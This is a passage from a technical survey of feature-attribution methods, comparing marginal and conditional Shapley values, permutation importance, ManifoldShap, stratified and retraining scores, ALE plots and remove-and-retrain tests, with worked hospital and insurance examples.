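Kumar and colleagues also identify problems that don't involve dependence between features. Suppose a model has one standard normal feature and predicts $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. The average prediction is 0. A person with $x=1$ gets a prediction of 2, so the feature's credit is 2 under either definition. This person may think that a higher $x$ would raise the prediction, but 2 is the maximum. If a model instead multiplies $d$ independent features with a mean of zero, every feature gets the same credit, $f(x)/d$, whatever its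 own value. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

A later paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), calls a feature relevant if it appears in some minimal rule that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for functions of yes/no inputs, irrelevant features can get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

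These results are good reasons not to treat a credit as advice or as a measure of logical necessity. They don't settle whether extrapolation is acceptable, because an analyst who switched from Shapley values to permutation importance or partial dependence plots would still have to decide what to do about the pregnant man. Sarpong and Commey, who are more tolerant of the disagreement, consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They are right about the formulas, but a user can still choose the wrong axioms for a particular purpose.

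### Freiesleben and König's argument from purpose

Freiesleben and König object to extrapolation because it usually produces information nobody needs. They don't claim that marginal explanations are false. In the same paper, they defend explanation methods that researchers have tricked, on the grounds that these methods still describe certain formal aspects of the model.

Freiesleben and König concede that such probes can help with debugging and robustness checks. But people also ask for explanations to audit a model, contest a decision, act on it or learn about the world. They believe that most of these purposes concern the region where the model is at least supposed to be qualified. Beyond that region, equally accurate models disagree, and the interpretation of an explanation becomes "very blurry". Explanations that stay within the data can also tell us something about the process that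 generated the data.

They also suspect that many disputes about how to sample unknown features are disputes about what the explanation is for. One person wants to explain the model's prediction, and another wants to explain the real outcome. Likewise, the explanation can refer to the program's entries or to the person's features.

Their weakest premise is about "most" purposes, for which they offer no count. For instance, an applicant who corrects one entry on a form may submit a combination that is missing from the training data. Their argument also gives a reason only to avoid predictions on inputs outside the data, not to share credit among correlated features, which is a separate property of the conditional method.

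### Two senses of "the model"

"The model" can mean the function $f$ on all possible inputs, or the predictor as used, meaning the inputs it actually receives and its outputs for them. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) adopt the second sense in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* when they argue that behaviour on the data manifold is what mainly characterises a model. Whether the main premises of the dispute hold depends on which sense is used.

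| Premise | Function on all inputs | Predictor as used |
|---|---|---|
| A feature the model ignores should get no credit | Clear, and marginal credits comply | May have no definite meaning |
| The same model should always get the same credits | Marginal credits comply | Conditional credits comply, but marginal ones may not |
| An analyst may set any entry to any value | True | True only if the result is a realistic input |
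| Equally good models disagree outside the data | True, but each answer is still a fact about its own function | True, and the answers are not part of the model |

To explain the first row, suppose again that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for every real input. The functions $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ are different, and each ignores one feature. But if we consider only their predictions on real inputs, they are the same predictor, and there is no answer to which feature that predictor ignores.

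The same example shows that no method can satisfy both sides. If a method gives ignored features no credit and its credits add up to the prediction minus the average, it must give all the credit to $x_1$ for the first function and to $x_2$ for the second. The two functions agree on all real inputs, so a method that must give such models the same credits cannot do this. Better sampling or more computation cannot remove the contradiction.

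An explanation that extrapolates can therefore describe a model's function correctly and still mislead readers about the predictor in use. Four hospital models made the same predictions for all real patients, but a pregnant woman's marginal credit for pregnancy ranged from −2.17 to +0.58 days among them. Each figure is correct for its own function, but none describes the predictor, because all four models are the same predictor when used on real patients.

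Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the model" fits the first sense. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object that conditional credits are true to the model as well as to the data. Their objection is right in the second sense, because a conditional credit changes if the model's predictions for real inputs change enough. It also changes if the population changes and the model stays the same, so it describes the model and the population together.

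### Attempts to have both

Michiels and colleagues want to report both kinds of information, and they give two examples in which the models have the same formula. In one, a court predicts reoffending from a person's record. Race is correlated with the record, but the model doesn't use it. The explanation should give race no credit. In the other, a hospital predicts heart attacks from heart rate, and obesity is correlated with heart rate. They want obesity to get some credit, because losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk.

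Their solution is to split each conditional credit into two parts, a step that *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) had already taken for credits based on a causal diagram. If the features in $S$ are known and feature $i$ comes next, the total change in the value is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid x_S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid x_S\big]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid x_S, x_i\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, x_i, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid x_S\big]}_{\text{through other features}}.$$

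The direct part is the effect of setting feature $i$ without updating the features that are still unknown, and the indirect part is the effect of updating them. For $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.9, the credit of 0.45 for $x_2$ at (1, 1) is entirely indirect, so a reader can see that the model doesn't use $x_2$. However, the direct part for $x_1$ is 0.55, not the marginal credit of 1.

Splitting the credit into direct and indirect parts requires extrapolation again. To calculate the direct part for pregnancy, the analyst has to set "pregnant" to yes without updating sex, which requires a prediction for pregnant men. The conditional credit for pregnancy is −2.13 days in all four hospital models, and this total describes how each model behaves in use. The split differs because it depends on the model's predictions outside the data: it is −1.88 direct and −0.25 indirect for the linear model,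 and −1.38 and −0.75 for the tree that starts with sex. The indirect part measures association, as Michiels and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't show that losing weight would help the heart patient. They also acknowledge that causal knowledge is often unavailable.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) splits average importance scores differently, into what a feature contributes alone, through interactions with other features, and through dependence on them. The method refits a model for each set of features, so it doesn't have to fill in values for missing features. But the number of refits grows exponentially with the number of features, and the result describes the data more than it describes any single model.

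Taufiq and colleagues keep the intervention and restrict where it can lead. Their method, ManifoldShap, fills in the unknown features as the marginal method does but discards every probe outside a chosen region $\mathcal{Z}$, such as the region where the data density exceeds a threshold:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\big].$$

If $\mathcal{Z}$ excludes pregnant men, the credits for a pregnant woman are −0.25 days for sex and −2.17 days for pregnancy in all four hospital models. A model's predictions outside $\mathcal{Z}$ cannot change these credits.

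In one test, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and an outcome equal to the first feature. The marginal method never ranked the second feature above the first, while ManifoldShap did so for 4% of 500 points and the conditional method for more than 30%. They then changed the function outside the region that contains 99.9% of the data, so that it also depended on the second feature there. After this change, the marginal method ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

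The researchers also built a deliberately deceptive classifier from records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. It used only race for realistic inputs and two irrelevant columns for all others. Marginal credits ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race, because their unrealistic probes made the classifier switch to those columns. Conditional credits did the same because the researchers had made the columns correlate with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first. This test is close to a best case for ManifoldShap, since it relied on the same estimate of which inputs are realistic as the classifier did. An auditor would have to guess which inputs a dishonest developer's classifier treated as realistic.

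The contradiction between the two senses also applies to ManifoldShap. If two yes/no features always agree, ManifoldShap keeps only the probes in which they agree, so its credits equal the conditional ones. A feature that the function ignores then gets half of the credit. Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in which enlarging the region $\mathcal{Z}$ brings the credits closer to the marginal ones but makes them more sensitive to extrapolation.

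Some compromises change what the credits explain. Taufiq and colleagues criticise an earlier method that multiplies the prediction by the data density $p(x)$, so that unrealistic inputs have little effect. For two independent standard normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$, the product $f(x)\,p(x)$ depends only on $x_2$, so the method gives no credit to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

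### Does the choice help people decide?

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants review cases with and without explanations. They showed the cases in random order and kept the screen the same for every formulation. Their statistical analysis accounted for case difficulty and participant experience.

None of the eight Shapley formulations reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates were imprecise. With conditional explanations, the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times those without an explanation, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Two other formulations raised confidence almost as much as the conditional one. The first compares each case with altered versions that would have received a different prediction, and the second replaces unknown features with their averages. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that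 people could rely too heavily on a model if explanations make them more confident but not more accurate.

Participants rated the "joint-marginal" formulation clearest. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 52% higher than average. The odds were 23% higher for the conditional formulation and 18% higher for the ordinary marginal one, but both of these differences were within the margin of error. The joint-marginal formulation draws each unknown feature separately from its own overall distribution. This breaks the dependence among the unknown features as well as their dependence on the known ones, so its probes can be even less realistic than those of the ordinary marginal method.

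People evidently can't tell from an explanation's clarity whether it relies on extrapolation. The results are a practical reason to be careful with conditional explanations in case review, but not evidence against conditioning as a description of a model. ManifoldShap and causal versions were not among the eight, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues considered them impractical for systems that must respond within milliseconds. Participants also never had to predict how the model would respond to a changed entry or find out whether it used a forbidden feature, the tasks on which the marginal and conditional methods give conflicting answers.

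## Keeping a probe within the data

An analyst who wants to avoid extrapolation can change the probes or train new models. The least demanding methods only rearrange existing data. Others need an estimate of how the features depend on each other, or a new model for each feature. When features are dependent, all of these methods change what the result means.

### Grouping dependent features

The simplest method is to shuffle dependent features together. In the hospital example, the analyst moves each patient's sex and pregnancy status to another row as a pair. Every pair then comes from a real patient, so no shuffled row describes a pregnant man.

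When sex and pregnancy are shuffled together, the importance score no longer depends on predictions for pregnant men. With squared error as the loss, shuffling pregnancy alone gives an importance of 0.23 in the model that predicts 6 days for a pregnant man, 0.41 in the model that predicts 3 days, and 1.51 in the model that predicts 14 days. Shuffling the two together gives 0.97 in all three models.

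Grouping needs no extra model, and the analyst can often choose the groups from subject knowledge. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) adds that an algorithm can form the groups, which helps with highly correlated data such as genetic measurements. But a group's score doesn't show how much each member contributes, and the shuffled rows are only realistic if the groups are independent of each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes abalone data in which every pair of the seven continuous measurements has a correlation above 0.775. The only suitable group would contain all seven, so its score would show little more than that the model uses its inputs.

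### Shuffling within subgroups

The analyst can score pregnancy on its own by shuffling its values only among patients of the same sex. Men then exchange values only with other men, so the shuffled data contain no pregnant men. Pregnancy scores 0.29 in every hospital model, whatever the model predicts for pregnant men.

*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes a general version of this method, which divides the data into subgroups with similar feature values. Within a subgroup, the score can be interpreted like ordinary permutation importance. Molnar and colleagues argue that such scores can be true to both the model and the data. However, the method assumes that the data separate into subgroups.

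Continuous features often remain correlated within each group. If two normally distributed features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.9 and the data is split at the median of $x_2$, the correlation within each half is still 0.78. With four equal groups, it falls to 0.37 in the middle two but is still 0.71 in the outer two, so shuffling $x_1$ within them still creates unusual combinations. Finer groups reduce the problem until they contain too few examples to shuffle. Splitting ten features once each gives 1,024 possible groups, more than the hospital has patients.

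For random forests, the trees themselves can supply the subgroups. Debeer and Strobl describe the procedure that Strobl and colleagues introduced in 2008:

1. Test which other features are associated with the feature of interest.
2. In each tree, collect the split points of those features, and extend each split across the whole input space to form a grid.
3. Shuffle the feature within each cell of the grid, using examples left out of that tree's training sample, and record the loss of accuracy.
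4. Average the losses over all trees.

Debeer and Strobl found four faults in the existing software. It was slow, and its scores varied too much between samples. Its test for two continuous features detected only linear associations, so it missed the dependence between a feature and its square. It also selected features with negligible correlations in large samples, because p-values shrink as data accumulate. Their new version tests for an association between the groups that the trees' split points create. It detected the squared feature in almost all simulations and ran more than ten times as fast on a dataset with 105 features.

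### Stratified Shapley values

Subgroups can also keep Shapley values within the data. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, uses a linear spline, a line that changes slope at one point, as an example. The feature $x_1$ is standard normal, $x_2$ is 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the model is

$$f = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2.$$

Let $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_{12} = 2$. The slope is then 1 for negative $x_1$ and 3 for positive $x_1$, so the prediction at $x_1 = -1$ is −1. The average prediction is $2/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.80$, so the two credits must add up to −1.80.

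The marginal method also needs predictions for impossible pairs, such as $x_1 = -1$ with $x_2 = 1$. The formula continues the steeper line and gives −3. A decision tree that splits on $x_2$ first, and then finely on $x_1$, is flat beyond the data and gives 0. The two models agree on every real input, but their marginal values differ:

| Known features | Linear extrapolation | Flat extrapolation |
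|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $x_1$ | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | −0.40 |
| both | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The marginal credit of $x_2$ is therefore

$$\tfrac12(-1+2) + \tfrac12(0-0.80) = 0.10$$

for the formula, and

$$\tfrac12(-1+0.5) + \tfrac12(-0.40-0.80) = -0.85$$

for the tree. The same feature slightly raises the same prediction in one explanation and lowers it substantially in the other.

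Rozenfeld's remedy is to fill in unknown features only from examples with the same $x_2$. When $x_2 = 0$, the average prediction is −0.80, and the step from there to −1 gives $x_1$ a credit of −0.20. This calculation uses no impossible pairs. It leaves −1.60 unassigned, the difference between the subgroup's average and the overall average, and the analyst needs causal knowledge to assign it:

- If $x_1$ determines $x_2$, the whole difference goes to $x_1$, and the credits are −1.80 and 0.
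- If $x_2$ determines the sign of $x_1$, the difference goes to $x_2$, and the credits are −0.20 and −1.60.

These stratified credits equal the asymmetric Shapley values for the same causal direction and no longer depend on how the model extrapolates. But the credit of $x_2$ now differs by 1.60 between the two causal assumptions, which is more than the 0.95 difference between the two extrapolations. The remedy is an improvement only if the analyst knows the causal direction.

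In the hospital, the direction is clear because sex affects who can become pregnant. Women stay 4.84 days on average and all patients stay 5.42, so a pregnant woman's credit for sex is −0.58 days. Her credit for pregnancy is the remaining −1.84 days. Both credits are the same in every hospital model.

Rozenfeld also applied the method to about 680,000 French car insurance policies. Drivers aged 18 to 23 rarely have the low bonus-malus scores common among older drivers, because the score takes years to move away from its starting value. Rozenfeld compared each driver with others of the same age and assigned the differences between age groups to age. For drivers between 30 and 40, the ordinary marginal credits for age were negative, but the stratified ones showed no such effect. Nobody knows the correct credits for these data, so the example shows that the choice of method can change the credits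 on real data, but not that the stratified credits are right. The case was also convenient because only one pair of features in the model was strongly dependent.

### Sampling from the conditional distribution

If the data don't separate into subgroups, the analyst can estimate how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones, and draw replacement values from that distribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues warn that using only real examples that match the known values, as in the diabetes study, often leaves too few. Accepting similar values leaves more, but the analyst has to define "similar", and with many known features even similar examples become scarce.

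A Gaussian sampler assumes that all features together follow a normal distribution. It needs only their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. Given known values $x_S$, it draws the unknown features from a normal distribution with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, when $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.19. The sampler is fast but unsuitable for yes/no features. For a pregnant patient in the hospital, it would draw the value of "male" from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.49. About 15% of the draws would be closer to 1 (male) than to 0.

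A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption that each feature is normally distributed. The analyst uses each feature's ranks to convert it to a normal scale, samples on that scale, and converts the samples back. Incomes then keep their realistic spread, but the method still assumes that features depend on one another as they do in jointly normal data.

Chamma and colleagues use a cheaper method for permutation importance. They train a random forest to predict feature $j$ from the other features, shuffle its errors among the examples, and add them back to the predictions:

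$$\tilde x_{ij} = \hat x_{ij} + \big(x_{i'j} - \hat x_{i'j}\big),$$

where $i'$ is the example whose error lands on example $i$. This requires one small extra model per feature. The method kept the false-positive rate at the intended 5% in the simulations where ordinary shuffling did not.

The formula assumes that errors are interchangeable between examples. In the hospital, the forest would predict a pregnancy value of 0.08 for women and 0 for men. A pregnant woman's error is 0.92, and if the shuffle assigns it to a man, his pregnancy value becomes 0.92, which is impossible. Chamma and colleagues also propose drawing values from examples in the same leaf of the forest, which avoids this problem if the trees split on sex.

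Generative models make fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed. One type fits a tree for each set of known features and draws from the training examples in the matching leaf. Another trains a single neural network to fill in randomly hidden features. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) uses a forest as the generator and lets the analyst choose how strictly to condition on the other features.

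For Shapley values, the analyst can also skip sampling and use regression. The conditional value is the best prediction of the model's output from the known features alone:

$$v(S) = \arg\min_c\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The analyst therefore runs $f$ on the real training examples and trains a second model to predict the outputs from the features in $S$, so the original model never receives an artificial input. But $n$ features require $2^n-2$ regressions, which is 254 for 8 features and 16,382 for 14. A single regression can cover all sets if its inputs mark which features are hidden, but it needs a copy of the data for each set. With 1,000 examples and 16 features, that makes 65.5 million rows.

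Pretrained models for tabular data avoid the repeated training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives TabPFN the relevant columns of the training data with the model's outputs, and TabPFN predicts new outputs directly. TabPFN still has to make predictions for every set of features.

### Comparing the estimators

Olsen and colleagues compared these approaches on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the correct conditional credits. The methods that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. Among the others, generative models generally did best at low and moderate correlations, and separate regressions improved as the correlation increased. A regression worked better if its form was similar to that of the model under study, for example if both were forests.

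How quickly a method explains predictions depends on how much of the computation it does in advance. In one experiment, Gaussian sampling took about 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, mostly because it queried a slow model almost 16 million times. A flexible regression method took 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 in under a second.

On real data, the correct credits are unknown. Olsen and colleagues instead measured how well each method's values $\hat v(S)$ predict the model's output, averaged over sets of known features. This works as a ranking because

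$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-\hat v)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\hat v)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f-v)^2\big],$$

and the last term is the same for every method. But the last term is also unknown, so the analyst can't tell how far even the best method is from the truth. For the model $f = x_1$ and two features with a correlation of 0.9, a perfect method would score 0.095. An analyst with a score of 0.12 would have no way of knowing that most of it is unavoidable.

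On the abalone data, most methods that accounted for dependence between features scored between 1.2 and 1.7, while filling in features without regard to the known ones scored 8.7. For a forest that rated wines, a forest regression scored 0.071, while ignoring dependence scored 0.145. The best regression for a census dataset with 14 features took 35 days of processor time.

TabPFN did best on three of the five test cases, though two of these were versions of the abalone data and the third was nearly a tie. On one abalone version, it took about 4 minutes on a graphics card, while the previous best method needed almost 12 hours on an ordinary processor. The paper describes TabPFN as only slightly worse for tree-based models, but on the wine data TabPFN's best score was 0.129, much closer to the score from ignoring dependence than to the forest regression's. An analyst explaining a forest therefore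 still has good reason to use a tree-based method.

### Removing a feature and retraining

To compute importance scores without the conditional distribution, the analyst can drop a feature, train a new model, and measure how much the error rises. The version in the bike-rental comparison instead shuffles the feature before retraining, which keeps the number of columns the same. Both need a new model for each feature, but neither relies on extrapolation.

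Hooker and Mentch proved that these scores are closely related to conditional ones in linear models. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the average of feature $j$ is a linear function of the other features. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the part of $x_{ij}$ that a regression on the other features can't predict. If the analyst drops feature $j$ and refits the linear model by least squares, the average squared error rises by approximately

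$$\frac{\hat\beta_j^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{ij}^2.$$

If the analyst keeps the model and draws new values of feature $j$ from its conditional distribution, the expected rise is

$$\frac{2\hat\beta_j^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Var}(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,-j}),$$

which is about twice as large. The factor of two arises because a new model replaces the unpredictable part of the feature with its average, whereas sampling replaces it with another random value.

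The theorem as printed also puts a factor of two on the scores for replacing a column with random values and retraining. This appears to be a mistake, because a retrained linear model gives the random column a weight close to zero and should lose as much accuracy as if the column were removed. The factor doesn't affect the ranking. In their simulations with ten features, all the conditional and retraining scores ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation, for linear models, forests and neural networks.

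These scores all shrink when features are correlated, because the other features can predict more of $x_j$. For two normal features with a correlation of $\rho$, the share of each feature's variance that the other can't predict is $1-\rho^2$, or 19% at a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation in the ten-feature simulation, dropping both $x_1$ and $x_2$ raises the squared error by 0.32, while dropping only one raises it by 0.017. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features as well as single ones, since no set of single-feature scores reveals the joint effect.

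### Why the answer means something different

A small conditional score means that a feature adds little once the others are known. Debeer and Strobl illustrate the difference with a company that has developed two screening tests for a disease. If doctors will use only one test, the company should choose the one with the stronger overall association with the disease. If doctors already use an established test, the company should choose the one that adds more to that test's result. A very accurate test could be the better choice on its own but add less than the other because it duplicates the established test.

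Molnar and colleagues warn that two strongly dependent features can both have very low conditional scores even if each is important on its own. Low conditional scores are therefore a poor reason to discard several features at once.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) explains that a non-zero conditional importance score implies that the feature and the outcome are dependent given all the other features. A score of zero doesn't generally imply that they are independent given the others, since the model may have failed to learn the relationship. It does imply this if the model is optimal under cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers. Neither result shows whether the feature is related to the outcome when the other features are unknown.

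Retraining also changes which model the score describes. A model trained without the pregnancy feature can learn to use age or diagnosis in its place, which the original model might never have done. Chen, Covert and colleagues find it unsatisfying to treat separately trained models as an explanation of the original. Retraining scores suit an analyst deciding which data to collect, but not one auditing a model already in use.

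### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which the statisticians Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu proposed, are an alternative to partial dependence plots. They average small changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The analyst

1. divides the range of feature $j$ into intervals with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$;
2. takes the real examples in each interval, and gets predictions with the feature set to the lower edge and to the upper edge;
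3. averages the differences within each interval;
4. adds up these averages from left to right.

With $n_k$ examples in interval $k$, the height of the curve at $z_m$ is

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\big[f(z_k,x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1},x_{i,-j})\big],$$

and the analyst usually shifts the curve so that its average is zero. Each example moves by at most the width of its interval, so it stays close to the data if the intervals are narrow.

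For $f = x_1 + x_2$ and a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the ALE curve for $x_1$ has the correct slope of 1. Averaging the predictions for real examples near each value of $x_1$ would give a slope of 1.9, because $x_2$ rises with $x_1$. ALE avoids this by comparing each example only with a slightly altered copy of itself. It needs no extra model and only two predictions per example.

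ALE doesn't help with pregnancy. The only possible interval runs from "no" to "yes" and contains all patients, so the analyst would again need predictions for pregnant men. A wide gap in a continuous feature causes the same problem.

Interactions can also make the curve misleading. If $f = x_1x_2$ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the ALE curve for $x_1$ is a parabola, $0.45x_1^2$ up to a constant, even though the prediction is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$. The curve bends because each part of it uses different examples, so the curve doesn't show how one person's prediction would change across the whole range of $x_1$.

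Hooker and Mentch discuss another alternative, which is to approximate the model with a sum of one-feature curves:

$$f(x) \approx g_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n).$$

The analyst can fit these curves to the model's predictions for real examples, so no extrapolation is needed. But the sum leaves out interactions. Also, if two features are always equal, the data don't determine how to divide the effect between their curves.

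### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proposes confidence intervals for a score that measures how much of the variance in a model's predictions each feature accounts for. It divides the data into three parts and fits the conditional sampler on two of them to score the third, in rotation. Averaging a finite number of sampled predictions adds noise, and squaring the resulting error would bias the score. The method therefore draws two independent batches, with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and replaces the squared error with

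$$\big(f(x)-\hat v_a\big)\big(f(x)-\hat v_b\big).$$

The noise in the two factors is independent, so it cancels on average. With 500 examples and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of the simulations. Independent features are the case where conditional sampling is unnecessary, though. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the results for one of them got worse with more data:

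| Examples | Intervals containing the true score | Actual standard deviation | Average stated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating a conditional distribution when one feature almost determines another. A simpler explanation may be that the method averages over only 30 random orders of the features. Its formula uses the same orders for every example. A feature's contribution in this simulation is 8.41 if it comes before its correlated partner and 0.76 if it comes after. If the software draws 30 new orders for each of the three parts of the data, the random choice of orders alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.40, however many examples there are. Combined with the stated standard errors, this gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual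 values. Five features have only 120 possible orders, so using all of them would be an easy way to test this explanation.

A sampler with the wrong form introduces a separate error. When the paper used a Gaussian copula on data with a different kind of dependence, the intervals for the two dependent features contained the true score in only 80% and 88% of the simulations. The stated interval doesn't include this error because it is calculated on the assumption that the sampler is adequate. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends a single score for the whole group of features, or standard errors from resampled data.

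### The sampler is also a model

With conditional methods, the original model doesn't have to extrapolate, but the sampler may. Suppose the hospital's analyst wants to explain a prediction for a 52-year-old pregnant woman, and the training data contain no pregnant woman over 45. To fill in her blood pressure, a Gaussian sampler continues the trend from younger patients, while a tree-based sampler copies values from the oldest pregnant women in the data. The two samplers might fit the available records equally well and still give different credits. Regression has the same weakness, because the second model must predict the original model's output for a combination it has never seen.

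These errors are hard to detect because, as Chen, Covert and colleagues note, the true conditional expectations are unknown outside simple simulations. They also note that a generative model has to get an exponential number of conditional distributions right. Small samples make the problem worse. When Olsen and colleagues reduced the training data from 1,000 examples to 100, ignoring dependence became more competitive with the conditional methods, because those methods had less data to learn the dependence from.

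An analyst can check the sampler in the same ways as the original model. If a classifier can easily tell the sampled rows from real ones, the sampler is creating unrealistic inputs. Computing the credits with several different types of sampler shows how much the credits depend on the choice of sampler. If the credits for the 52-year-old differ between samplers, the analyst can report a single credit for pregnancy, age and blood pressure together, which doesn't require filling in one of them from the others.

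## Removing parts of images, text and networks

To find out what an image classifier or language model relies on, analysts often remove part of the input or network and check how the output changes. They cover a dog's head with a grey square, mask a word, or set an internal unit to zero. Each change gives the later layers inputs that did not occur in training. If accuracy falls, the removed part may have carried information, or the network may just be reacting to an unfamiliar input.

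In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their ResNet-50 classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and about five sixths of the original fall came from unfamiliarity.

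### The ROAR test

Sara Hooker and colleagues added retraining to the deletion tests described earlier, in which a good heat map (a ranking of pixels by importance) makes accuracy fall quickly. They named their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester

1. ranks the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test;
2. replaces the top 10% in each image with the average colour;
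3. trains five new networks from random weights on the altered training images, and averages their accuracy on the altered test images;
4. repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels;
5. compares the results with those for a random ranking and for a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) did no better than the random ranking, and usually worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, also did no better. Squaring the values before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, did far better than random. Without retraining, the three basic methods had all appeared to work. These results are from 2018 and cover one network architecture, so they are weak evidence about newer explanation methods.

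Like other retraining scores, ROAR can be criticized for examining a different model from the original. Sara Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information.

The ROAR paper illustrates its objection to deletion without retraining with a toy example. All 16 features share a common source of noise, and only four carry information about the label. When the 12 uninformative features were deleted first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features started to go. The paper treats the quick fall as an error of the deletion test. But the fitted model does use the 12 features to estimate the shared noise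 and subtract it from the other four, so the test correctly showed that the model depends on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four alone, so ROAR correctly showed that the 12 aren't needed to predict the label.

ROAR also provides little information about single images. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR tests which variables matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a specific prediction.

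A later criticism is that ROAR favours smooth heat maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, since retraining for every method and every step takes a lot of computation. Two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than its own, and smoothing its own maps closed the gap. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) analyses smoothed maps using the general form of this argument, a theorem called the data processing inequality, which says that processing a signal never adds information to it. Smooth maps probably score better because removing pixels by a smooth map deletes whole patches, while scattered deletions leave neighbouring pixels from which a retrained network can recover the content.

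### Choosing a filler

Sarpong and Commey list zeros, averages, values from a training example and blurred copies among the usual replacements for a missing feature, but every replacement has some side effect.

Filling a region with a constant colour removes all its detail but adds a shape with sharp edges. It also fails to measure the importance of anything that is already that colour. Painting a black cat's fur black changes nothing, so the fur is assigned no importance. Blurring adds no sharp edges, but it leaves the coarse colours and outlines in place. A blurred sky still looks like sky, so the classifier may still have the information that blurring was meant to remove.

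Filler from a generative model looks the most natural. But if the analyst deletes a dog's ear, the generator will probably add another ear based on the rest of the dog. The prediction then hardly changes, even if the classifier relies heavily on ears. Like a conditional importance score, the result measures what the ear adds to the rest of the picture. The generator may also be wrong about unusual pictures. Deletion scores can't show which filler is best because, as described earlier, they favour explanations that use the same filler as the test.

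Deleting words from text can mislead even when the result reads naturally. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing the word with a mask marker avoids this. Models such as BERT learned by filling in a small share of hidden words, so one marker is familiar to them, but a sentence with half its words hidden is unfamiliar.

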